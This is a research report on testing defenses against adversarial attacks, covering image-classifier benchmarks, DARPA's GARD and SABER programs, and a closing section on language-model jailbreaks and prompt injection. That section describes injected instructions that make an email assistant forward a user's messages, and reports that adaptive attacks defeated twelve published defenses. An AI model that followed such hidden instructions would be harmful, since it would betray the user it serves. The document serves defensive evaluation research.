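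Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is $-(10-6)/(10-2) = -0.5$. With the multiplied scores it is $-(1000-600)/(1000-200)$, also −0.5, so inflating the scores no longer stops the attack.

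AutoAttack consists of:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong label at a time, trying the nine that score highest on the original picture.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not mislead it.

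An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it, as the 2019 guide had recommended. The table shows why one attack would not be enough. It gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with a pixel budget of about 8.

| Defense | Reported by its developers | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
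| A model by Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| A new training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| A variant of adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Auto-PGD with the usual loss barely affects Pang and colleagues' model, but two other attacks make it misclassify every picture. FAB has no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, whose design makes gradients unreliable, but Square Attack works well against it.

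Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the developers' figure was 0.03 points lower, but they had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

These results strongly suggest that most of the original tests were too weak. AutoAttack is still not an adaptive attack, because it runs the same attacks on every defense. Croce and Hein proposed it as "the minimal test for any new defense." Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for k-Winners-Take-All and reduced the accuracy of the version they tested to 0.16%.

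### A leaderboard with restricted entry

A fixed set of attacks is more trustworthy if the defenses can't easily disable it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore limited which defenses could enter their leaderboard:

- The model must have gradients that are not zero in general. This excludes defenses that round the input, such as thermometer encoding.
- It must give the same answer every time, which excludes random resizing and similar defenses.
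- It must not run an optimization loop whenever it classifies a picture, as Defense-GAN does.

Many of the defenses that researchers broke in 2018 would fail one of these conditions. Croce and colleagues argue that unless such defenses come with a proof, they often only make attacks harder to run. Testing them properly requires a custom attack, which is slow and hard to standardize. But the conditions also keep good defenses of the excluded kinds off the leaderboard.

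GARD also relied on published attacks, but its testbed, Armory, accepted defenses that make such attacks fail without making the model more robust. Armory's usual baseline, JPEG compression, would not qualify for RobustBench because its rounding step blocks gradients. RobustBench's organizers excluded some types of defense to make standard attacks more reliable. GARD covered a wider range of defenses and would have needed custom attacks to get equally reliable results.

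RobustBench, like GARD, separates the people who test a defense from the people who build it. To enter, a developer must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The organizers may temporarily list a developer's own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the developer never shares the model.

If the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, the software also warns that AutoAttack may have missed something. The organizers based this rule on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The warning can't catch every mistake, because all four attacks might miss the same weakness.

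Anyone may submit a stronger attack to RobustBench, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy found next to AutoAttack's figure. For example, it lists MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, at 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version. The gap is small, as one would hope for a defense that meets the entry conditions, but this is only one defense, and its developers ran the adaptive attack themselves.

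The leaderboard's adversarial rankings cover only small changes to whole images. Croce and colleagues listed patches as a possible later addition and warned that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy.

### What the leaderboard shows about progress

The description of the RobustBench software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a top CIFAR-10 model from 2024 with 73.71% accuracy under attack. The best model in 2021 scored 66.56%. An ordinary model on the same list gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right, but none of them right under attack.

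These figures allow a rough comparison with GARD's targets. If the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model is the baseline, the 2024 model scores

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{73.71-0}{94.78-0} \approx 0.78, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{73.71-0}{44.04-0} \approx 1.67.$$

The best model on the field's most studied problem would thus pass GARD's first phase. In the second phase, it would meet the DFOM target of 0.7 but miss the DIBD target of 2. CIFAR-10 pictures are also far smaller than those DARPA wanted teams to protect.

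Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with models trained without a defense, because papers on robustness rarely include that comparison. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, there were published results for an undefended network of exactly the same design, and the robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. For 30 ImageNet models, the average loss was 8.5 points. DARPA's two scores for GARD didn't directly measure this loss of accuracy either.

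A high rank doesn't prove that a training method is better, either. *FastAT Benchmark*, a 2026 comparison of faster kinds of adversarial training, points out that RobustBench's entries differ in network design, training budget and training data. Several of the top models were trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. A developer who copies the method without the extra data and computing power probably won't get the same score.

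RobustBench is still used, though its growth seems to have slowed. The latest news item in the software's description is from May 2022, and the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison are from 2024. But *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a defense paper from September 2026, calls AutoAttack the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

### Testing the attacks

Other researchers have begun to rank attacks instead of defenses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models and plots how accuracy falls as the budget grows. At each budget, it compares every attack with the one that lowers accuracy the most. If the best attack leaves 40% of images correctly classified and another leaves 50%, the second attack has a gap of ten points. An attack's score depends on its total gap over all budgets.

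This makes a badly written or poorly tuned attack easy to spot, but it does not reveal a weakness that every attack in the collection misses, because the reference is only the best result so far.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of the checks that the 2019 guide left to testers. Its name seems to stand for "automated adversarial robustness testing" rather than refer to IBM's library. The system detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. Developers may also invent kinds of masking that were not among the 12.

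*Auto-ART* also includes a preliminary measure that is about 30 times as fast as the comparison test. On ten RobustBench models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, which means that both methods put about 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. That is good enough to decide which models to test first. But AutoAttack itself gives only an upper bound on robustness, so agreement with it doesn't show that either ranking is right.

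### Eleven patch defenses on one benchmark

Research on patches took longer to get a common test. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from 2025, describes itself as the first benchmark of patch defenses and covers 11 defenses, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Earlier papers placed patches differently and used different settings, so their results were hard to compare. The benchmark held these choices constant and focused on detecting pedestrians.

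They made 94 kinds of patches and pasted them into photographs from two public collections to make 94,000 images. About 60% are for training defenses and the rest are for testing. The table shows results for six of the defenses against patches meant to hide people. The score is average precision for detecting people, so a higher score is better for the defender. The second column gives the average over attacks and detectors, and the third gives the worst result for any combination.

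| Defense | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| *Segment and Complete* (GARD) | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

All six help on average, but the averages hide some much lower scores. The GARD-funded defense, *Segment and Complete*, roughly doubles the undefended score and was the fastest of the nine uncertified defenses, but three of the defenses listed here protect the detection of people much better.

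These attacks target the detectors, not the defenses. The defenses rank differently under the team's adaptive attacks, which "substantially bypass existing defenses." Zmask and Jedi, near the bottom of this table, were among those that held up relatively well. PAD did too, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a car. Someone choosing a defense by the standard results alone could therefore pick one that a determined attacker would get past over one that would hold up better.

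The results also show that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Researchers have often used APRICOT to measure how well a defense finds patches, which doesn't by itself show how well the defense protects the detector.

The team also tested 30 kinds of printed patches, using a phone to photograph them at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks weakened with distance. The defenses did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, within about 30 degrees, where scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles would overstate how well the defenses work head-on, which is the view an attacker would try to arrange.

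### What the benchmark says about APRICOT

The benchmark's developers consider APRICOT too small, and its range of attacks too narrow, for a thorough test. Their own collection has about 93 times as many images, and they report that training on it improves defenses more than training on earlier collections does.

They also complain that APRICOT and another collection, GAP, don't sort patches by the detector they target. This seems unfair in APRICOT's case, because MITRE's team designed equal numbers of patches for three named detectors and reported results for each.

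Like APRICOT, the new collection contains fixed patches that can't be adapted to a defense. Its developers call it a worst-case test because they optimized each patch with full access to a detector, but their own adaptive tests confirm that an attacker who also knows the defense is more dangerous. GARD's green-screen images allow testers to adapt patches to the defense.

GARD's influence is easiest to see in the benchmark, which includes a defense that GARD paid for and treats APRICOT, a dataset that DARPA released through GARD, as one of the two main collections to improve on. Later researchers found both useful enough to compare their work with. However, the APRICOT photographs predate GARD's planned start, so the program may deserve more credit for distributing the dataset than for creating it.

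### Did GARD come early enough?

GARD's wider influence is harder to establish because testing improved during the program for unrelated reasons. If GARD had caused the improvement, testing should have changed after the program began and in the direction DARPA was pushing.

DARPA issued its call for proposals only six days before the 2019 testing guide appeared. Even DARPA's first notice, in January, left little time to write a guide in response. The guide's advice also comes directly from the failed defenses of 2017 and 2018.

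Work under GARD was due to begin on December 1, 2019. Less than three months later, Tramèr and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for testing defenses, and the papers they examined were older. So before GARD could have produced results, developers had already accepted that they should do adaptive testing, even if they often did it badly.

In March 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack as an answer to the difficulty of following the 2019 guide, and later researchers describe it the same way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, justifies AutoAttack by citing the guide's advice to use varied attacks and check that they have finished. The guide also advises using adaptive attacks, which AutoAttack doesn't supply, so researchers who cite the guide to justify AutoAttack are following only part of its advice.

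Given these dates, GARD cannot have been the source of adaptive testing and is unlikely to have been the source of AutoAttack. It could have influenced patch research, most of which came later.

### Who used GARD's tools?

A count of defense papers that report results from Armory, ART or RobustBench would be better evidence than the individual papers discussed here, especially if it separated GARD-funded teams from everyone else. If many outside teams had reported Armory results, that would strongly suggest that the program changed how they work. The individual papers do suggest what such a count would have to distinguish.

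ART is also used outside GARD. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) used its implementation of PGD as the main attack in *Ares*, a system in which an attacker and a defender take turns. They tested a defense that answers each query with a model chosen at random from a small group. The attacker always won eventually, and adversarial training only slightly delayed this. They traced the result to gradients the models shared, which let a change made to fool one model fool another.

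But this isn't evidence of GARD's influence, because ART already included PGD in 2018. A paper would show that influence only if it used something the program added. Ahmed and colleagues also called measurements made with libraries such as ART misleading, because the libraries' attacks don't react to what a defender does.

Armory is a better indicator of GARD's influence than ART, since Two Six wrote it for the program. *Segment and Complete* used a detector from Armory, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* followed one of GARD's evaluations. Both papers acknowledge GARD funding, so they show that GARD's own researchers used its tools, but not that anyone outside the program did.

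RobustBench's influence is easier to trace. It lists defenses from dozens of papers by many groups, all measured the same way, and other researchers have based studies on it. Croce and colleagues mention ART once, as one of seven libraries that supply attacks. Someone who wants to compare a new image classifier with the best existing ones has an obvious reason to use RobustBench, and Armory offers no equivalent ranking.

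### People who worked on both sides

In most of the known connections, researchers brought academic testing methods into GARD. Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, for example, helped write the 2019 guide and then released the self-study course that DARPA distributed. Researchers could also have carried GARD's methods into their other work, but there is less evidence of this.

Dimitris Tsipras also links the 2019 guide to GARD. He helped write the guide and later worked on *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of poisoning that acknowledges GARD. The acknowledgment doesn't show whether GARD funded him or another contributor.

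A shared connection to IBM isn't enough to link *Ares* to GARD. IBM was a partner in the program, and Kevin Eykholt, who put stickers on a stop sign in 2017, was at IBM Research when he worked on *Ares*.

Researchers at Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL in Switzerland built AutoAttack and RobustBench. DARPA doesn't list any of these institutions as a producer of GARD's public tools. German public funds paid for Croce and Hein's work. RobustBench also had support from the US National Science Foundation and from Army and Navy research offices, so US military money helped build the standard leaderboard, but apparently not through GARD.

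### Who could require better tests?

Funders and reviewers can change how researchers test defenses by requiring better tests for payment or publication. The clearest evidence of GARD's influence would be contracts or review guidelines that refer to its methods.

GARD's own terms did some of this. Teams had to hand over their code and submit to outside testing, which is more than most journals and conferences required. But the terms applied only to teams that DARPA paid, and they relied on published attacks, so in that important respect they were less demanding than the academic standard.

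In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues thank reviewers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference for a suggestion that made the paper's discussion of standard and adaptive attacks more balanced. This is a small example of academic reviewers asking about adaptive testing without any visible prompting from DARPA. RobustBench's entry rules also put pressure on developers, who must share a model to get a verified place on the leaderboard.

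### Was testing as poor as DARPA claimed?

In December 2021, when it released GARD's tools, DARPA wrote that methods for testing defenses were few and that the existing ones "lack rigor and sophistication." This was out of date for attacks that make small changes to images. By then, researchers had a detailed testing guide, standard ways to get past rounding and randomness in defenses, worked examples of attacks on thirteen defenses, AutoAttack, and more than 120 evaluations on RobustBench.

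DARPA had a stronger point about how developers used these methods. The methods could expose weak defenses, but many developers had not used them well. DARPA noted that developers often believed a defense worked against many attacks when a slight variation could defeat it. Croce and Hein's results support this, since AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of almost every model they tried.

The claim was also closer to the truth outside image classification. RobustBench had no rankings for patches, sound or video, while Armory had tests for all three and for combinations of sensors. If *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* was the first public benchmark of patch defenses, none existed until 2025, although GARD had been doing this internally for years. DARPA's public releases didn't rank the teams' defenses, so outside researchers could download the tests but had no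 list of scores to beat.

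## What did the Defense Department do with GARD's tools?

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) adopted GARD's two main pieces of software, and contractors rebuilt both for the office's testing program. Much of what GARD added, including most of its test scenarios, seems to have been left in a version of Armory that Two Six has retired. In 2025 DARPA opened a different program, SABER, which pays teams to attack military AI systems in the field.

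### The transfer to the CDAO

In 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said the agency had given the CDAO "some of those tools and capabilities" from GARD, according to DefenseScoop. He had just been discussing the program's defenses but did not say which ones he meant. The Pentagon had created the CDAO in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the department. Turek called it a natural partner because tools that reach it can spread from there and users can then adapt them to military needs.

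Documents support his account better for the testing tools than for the defenses. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) includes ART, credited to IBM, and Armory, credited to Two Six, in a table of testing tools. It marks both as existing open-source software. Anyone could have downloaded them, so the listing alone doesn't prove that DARPA handed anything over.

The introduction to *Armory-library*, Two Six Technologies' successor to the original testbed, provides better evidence. In it, the company acknowledges funding from its DARPA contract and from a US Army contract for JATIC, the CDAO's testing program, so the department paid for more work on Armory after the GARD version.

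The CDAO's table doesn't list any defenses from GARD's university teams. Some may have reached the office as part of ART, since Draper said universities had developed most of the algorithms GARD supplied through ART. Otherwise, the only evidence that defenses were transferred is Turek's statement.

### HEART, a smaller ART for military testers

JATIC stands for Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, says JATIC was meant to solve the problem of each military program developing its own testing tools, with little assurance that they would work together. JATIC's tools therefore follow shared conventions, called MAITE, for exchanging models, datasets, and the like. These conventions are meant to let a tester prepare a drone's object detector once, attack it with one tool, and use another to test how it handles ordinary changes in the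 image.

IBM's contribution is HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* calls it a "curated subset" of ART. It keeps some of ART's core attacks and defenses and adds:

- support for the MAITE conventions,
- metadata, which testers can use to check the quality of an assessment,
- guides and worked examples,
- an application for people who write little code.

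*Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page for a 2025 conference, says that IBM built HEART with JATIC and focused on military uses such as drones and surveillance.

HEART appears to leave out ART's tools for poisoning training data, copying a model and extracting private data. The keywords in *heart-library*, the package's listing on the software index Libraries.io, include black-box attacks, white-box attacks and perturbations, but not poisoning, model copying or data extraction. A smaller selection has advantages, because ART has more than 55 attacks, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (Cankurt, 2026), and many testers wouldn't know which to choose.

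HEART has nevertheless grown. According to the release notes in Safety's *heart-library*, version 0.4.0 added mean average precision (mAP) and a patch attack that needs only black-box access. It also added an attack that alters a picture until the network's internal response to it resembles the response to a different picture. Version 0.5.0 was out by September 2025.

The application for people who write little code makes standard attacks easier to run, but it is less likely to help with adaptive attacks, which testers usually have to write themselves.

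HEART shows that the department found ART useful. It is weaker evidence of GARD's influence, because IBM had started ART before the program and might have adapted it for military testers even without GARD.

### What Armory became

Armory-library replaces the original Armory's configuration files and containers with an ordinary Python package that testers call from their own programs. They assemble the test themselves, and the package measures the model first without an attack, then under attack, and then under attack with a defense in place. This is more flexible, but testers no longer get the ready-made tests that were part of Armory's value.

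The new package also covers fewer attacks. Two Six Technologies' *IARPA BENGAL Proposers Day* (2023), which presented the package to the intelligence research agency IARPA, listed evasion and poisoning attacks on tasks that included speech recognition, tracking, and combined radar and optical images. That list matches the old testbed. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a later description of the package, mentions image classification and object detection, and describes evasion attacks as the specialty and poisoning as planned for a future release. The new package therefore doesn't seem to include GARD's work on poisoning, with its perfect filter and its measures of bias.

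That description uses JPEG compression as its example of a defense, which had made several of Armory's own baseline results worse. Armory-library also requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART, although ART had reached 1.20.1 by July 2025. Testers who install Armory-library in the normal way therefore don't get anything IBM added between those versions.

Two Six says the old package is only for GARD's own teams and tells everyone else to use the new one. Outsiders may not have followed this advice. The table compares the two packages using figures that Ecosyste.ms collected around mid-2025.

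| | Original Armory | Armory-library |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes in the past year | 0 | 73 |
| People who made them | 0 | 3 |
| Open issues (bug reports and requests) | 73 | 15 |
| Users who bookmarked it on GitHub | 183 | 18 |
| Package downloads in a month | 227 | 61 |

The retired testbed was downloaded almost four times as often as its replacement, so few people seem to have switched. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because automated systems account for some of them and one user may download a package many times.

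### Draper's hope for a community

Before GARD ended, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that DARPA tries to start something that can sustain itself and then leaves. He hoped that by 2024 an "active international open-source community" would carry on the work without DARPA funding. IBM would organize it around ART and Two Six around Armory. He expected universities to contribute new defenses and companies to contribute testing methods.

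ART comes closest to this. It has about 6,000 bookmarks on GitHub, and Draper pointed out that the Linux Foundation's AI branch had promoted it to "graduated" status, which recognizes active and widely used projects. OpenTrain's page on the 2018 paper by Nicolae and colleagues dates the latest change to ART's code to about December 2025. But the project still depends on IBM. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says that the company's own team leads development, even though IBM has donated the software to the foundation.

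Armory has not met Draper's hope. Only five people had ever opened an issue for Armory-library, and two of the most active were developers Two Six lists as its authors. A healthy open-source project gets most of its bug reports from people outside the development team. Armory continued partly because another defense office helped pay for Armory-library through JATIC.

### Do official testers have to use any of this?

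In May 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) posted a short page about DARPA's GARD program that listed Armory, ART, the APRICOT photographs and Google's self-study course. The page encouraged "interested researchers" to use them but did not require anyone testing a weapon or a vehicle to do so.

The CDAO's guidance page for testing comes a little closer to giving instructions. It lists six essential questions that a team should ask itself, such as whether its metrics suit the task and whether it can monitor a system after deployment. None of the six is about attackers, but the page links to JATIC, where testers can find tools such as HEART.

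CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) lists adversarial testing as one of its areas of work and warns that adversaries will adjust to a system's weaknesses. But it gives this as a reason to monitor systems in use, not to require testing with an adaptive attack before anyone uses them.

By March 2025 the department had established steps for testing cybersecurity but still had none for AI security, according to the slides that Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the DARPA manager in charge of SABER, prepared for bidders. He added that no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying and using teams that attack AI systems. Bastian was presenting a new program and had a reason to stress what was missing. Still, his account fits the other documents, which recommend tools without requiring a particular kind of attack.

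NIST, the civilian standards agency, has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and has its own open-source testbed, Dioptra. The taxonomy can give testers a common vocabulary, and Dioptra can give them a place to run attacks, but both are voluntary and don't require a military program to run those attacks.

### SABER attacks whole systems

DARPA announced its next program on the subject in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals. SABER will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. GARD, by contrast, had excluded attacks on military systems.

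DARPA's main reason is that nobody knows how well laboratory attacks work in the field. In most research, the attacker has the model's weights and full control over its input. A patch placed outdoors has to work from changing angles and in changing light, despite weather and glare. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve. Bastian's slides illustrate this with the stop-sign experiment by Eykholt and colleagues.

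Bastian also argued that testers focused too narrowly on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said that sensors, data links and the training pipeline are open to attack too. A red team might break into a database and poison the training data, or use radio interference to corrupt what a sensor detects. The team is allowed to hack a vehicle to change the model's weights, but not simply to hack the steering, because that would not test the AI.

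On one slide Bastian wrote that "no adequate techniques and tools exist" for this kind of red team, and on the same slide he credited ART's documentation for a picture. He wanted tools that combine physical, digital, cyber and electronic attacks on a working vehicle, which GARD had never set out to build, so his statement is a weaker criticism of GARD than it seems.

SABER also differs from GARD on adaptive attacks, because it pays for new attacks while GARD relied on published ones. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will learn from each round and that its access will range from white-box to "hidden-box," which presumably means that the team cannot even query the system. The team will be able to adjust its attacks to a particular target. But the FAQ also says that SABER "is not interested in defense." The red team will share what it finds with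 the system's developers, but making the system more robust is outside the program.

### How SABER keeps score

DARPA will judge the red team by a single number:

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle normally averages 20 miles per hour and the attack slows it to 16, $P$ is 0.8. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. A higher score is better for the attacker. In each exercise, DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above its starting value by the third month, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

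The red team could reach the last target without doing any more damage. In an invented example, the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The first attack has $P=0.8$, $T=0.6$ and $C=0.4$, which gives a score of $1/0.65 \approx 1.54$. Months later, the team has made the same attack much faster and cheaper, with $T=0.15$ and $C=0.10$. The vehicle still slows only to 16 miles per hour, but the score is now $1/0.4625 \approx 2.16$, an increase of just over 40%.

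A cheap, fast attack is a bigger threat than a slow, expensive one, so the increase means something. It doesn't tell a commander how badly an attack would impair the vehicle, and for that DARPA would have to report $P$ separately. (Bastian's slides call the inverse of the score a proxy for risk, but the inverse goes down as attacks improve, so a lower value would mean a higher risk.)

### Where SABER stood in 2026

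DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but it signed at least two of the contracts on February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to DARPA's award notice (2026), and Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to a copy of another notice on BidPulsar. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Kitware had also built tools for JATIC, so at least one company has been involved in both efforts.

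The plan allows 24 months. If they began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

The public may learn even less about SABER's results than about GARD's. DARPA placed no general restrictions on what GARD's researchers could publish, but participants in SABER exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve publications about SABER in advance. DARPA hopes that DOT&E, among other offices, will use SABER's methods, so official testers could adopt them without outsiders being able to check how well they work.

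## Are defenses for language models tested by the same rules?

Defenses for language models were mostly not tested by the same rules at first. Adaptive testing had been the accepted standard for image defenses since about 2020, but when researchers turned from image classifiers to language models, many of them tested defenses against fixed lists of known attacks. In 2025, a team that included several of the people who had helped set that standard re-tested twelve language-model defenses and defeated all of them. Some researchers and AI companies now report adaptive tests, but others still rely on known attacks.

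### Forbidden answers and hidden instructions

Most of these defenses are meant to stop one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, a user writes a request that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's other messages to a stranger.

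Prompt injection is an evasion attack. It matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

### Why text is harder to test

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacking and defending language models, gives several reasons why testing has become harder. One is that text comes in separate units. PGD works on images because it can change a pixel value slightly, say from 100 to 101, and then follow the gradient again. A word can't be changed slightly, so the gradient is a much poorer guide to which word to try. Automated attacks on image classifiers find failures that no person could, but skilled people are still better than programs at attacking language models. A tester therefore can't get a strong attack just by running standard code for longer.

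An attack's success is also harder to measure. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a language model's answer to a forbidden request is harmful. Researchers usually have another language model judge this, and its mistakes can make a defense look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge would recognize 80 of them. A defense that filters answers the same way the judge does blocks those 80. The judge misses the other 20, so the attack's measured success rate is 0% instead of 20%.

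Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks, works this way. But realistic tasks take a lot of work to build, and most tests of this kind still use simulated environments.

Researchers also have not agreed on a limit to what an attacker may write. Image researchers could compare defenses under a rule that no pixel value may change by more than 8. A language model's forbidden answers stay forbidden whatever the user types, so almost any text counts as a possible attack. Some of these attacks prove nothing, though, such as pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

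Without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, testers can't use some of the sanity checks in the 2019 guide, such as gradually raising that limit and plotting the accuracy. The closest substitute is the number of attempts, which some developers now report.

Many of the most important language models are available only through their developers' servers. The developers may change them without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

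A fixed list of attacks is no better a test for language models than it was for image models. If strong attacks on language models are harder to find, surviving weak ones is even less evidence of robustness.

### Twelve defenses re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses, representing four approaches, against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

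| Approach | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that relies on something hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100%, 95% |

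Meta SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran the same attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and got success rates as low as 1%, so a developer who ran only these attacks would have had good reason to think the defense worked.

Readers can't use the rates to rank the defenses, because the team tested each defense with its developer's own procedure where it could. The AgentDojo results come from only 80 cases, but a rise from 2% to 96% is too large to be due to chance. Because the team chose the defenses for variety, the results don't show what share of all language-model defenses would fail.

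An attack that used no knowledge of the MELON defense succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of it succeeded 95%. A tester who left out the second attack would have concluded that MELON stops about a quarter of attacks, when it stops only about one in twenty if the attacker knows how it works.

The team also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants didn't know whether a defense was in place, but they could watch how the agent responded and try again.

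Nasr and colleagues write that the lessons of earlier research "seem to have been overlooked" in the move to language models. They also call the adaptive testing of these defenses "strictly worse" than it was in the field a decade ago. That second claim seems doubtful, since almost none of the image defenses in the 2017 re-evaluation had faced an adaptive attack. A comparison with 2020 supports their criticism better, because by then most developers of image defenses at least tried to test adaptively.

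Researchers working on image classifiers had therefore adopted the norm, but it carried over only partly to language models. Data Sentinel's developers tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, but those attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same mistake in tests of image defenses.

### Which papers of 2026 test adaptively

*AutoDojo* (June 2026) reports that most defenses against prompt injection are still tested only against the fixed, handwritten attacks that come with benchmarks such as AgentDojo. The paper promotes a new adaptive benchmark, which is an incentive to stress the gap, but its description matches what Nasr and colleagues found eight months earlier.

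Some developers do test their defenses against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defense for agents and includes a test in which the attacker gets a written description of the defense and can see which of the agent's actions the defense blocked. The paper also warns that fixed tests can greatly overestimate robustness.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, went further and made an adapting attacker part of the training. WARD is a guard, a separate model that looks at each web page an agent visits and decides whether it contains an injection. After training it on about 177,000 examples, the team ran a loop:

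1. An attacking model writes an injection and revises it up to five times, using what it learned from earlier failures.
2. A second model discards attempts that are unrealistic or wouldn't serve the attacker's goal.
3. The team trains the guard on the injections that got past it.
4. The attacker starts again on the improved guard.

This is a form of adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues point out that for images, only this kind of training gave meaningful robustness, while training on attacks prepared in advance did not.

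Cao and colleagues then tested WARD with the same kind of attacker on websites it had not seen. Almost no attacks succeeded when the attacker had five attempts per case. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 3.1% of cases against one size of the guard and 5.6% against the other. The team also tested WARD against attacks other than the one used in training, as the 2019 guide advises. For this they used PIArena, an outside set of adaptive attacks on tasks such as answering questions and writing code. In 1,700 cases, about 3% of attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 46% against Data Sentinel and 92% against PromptGuard.

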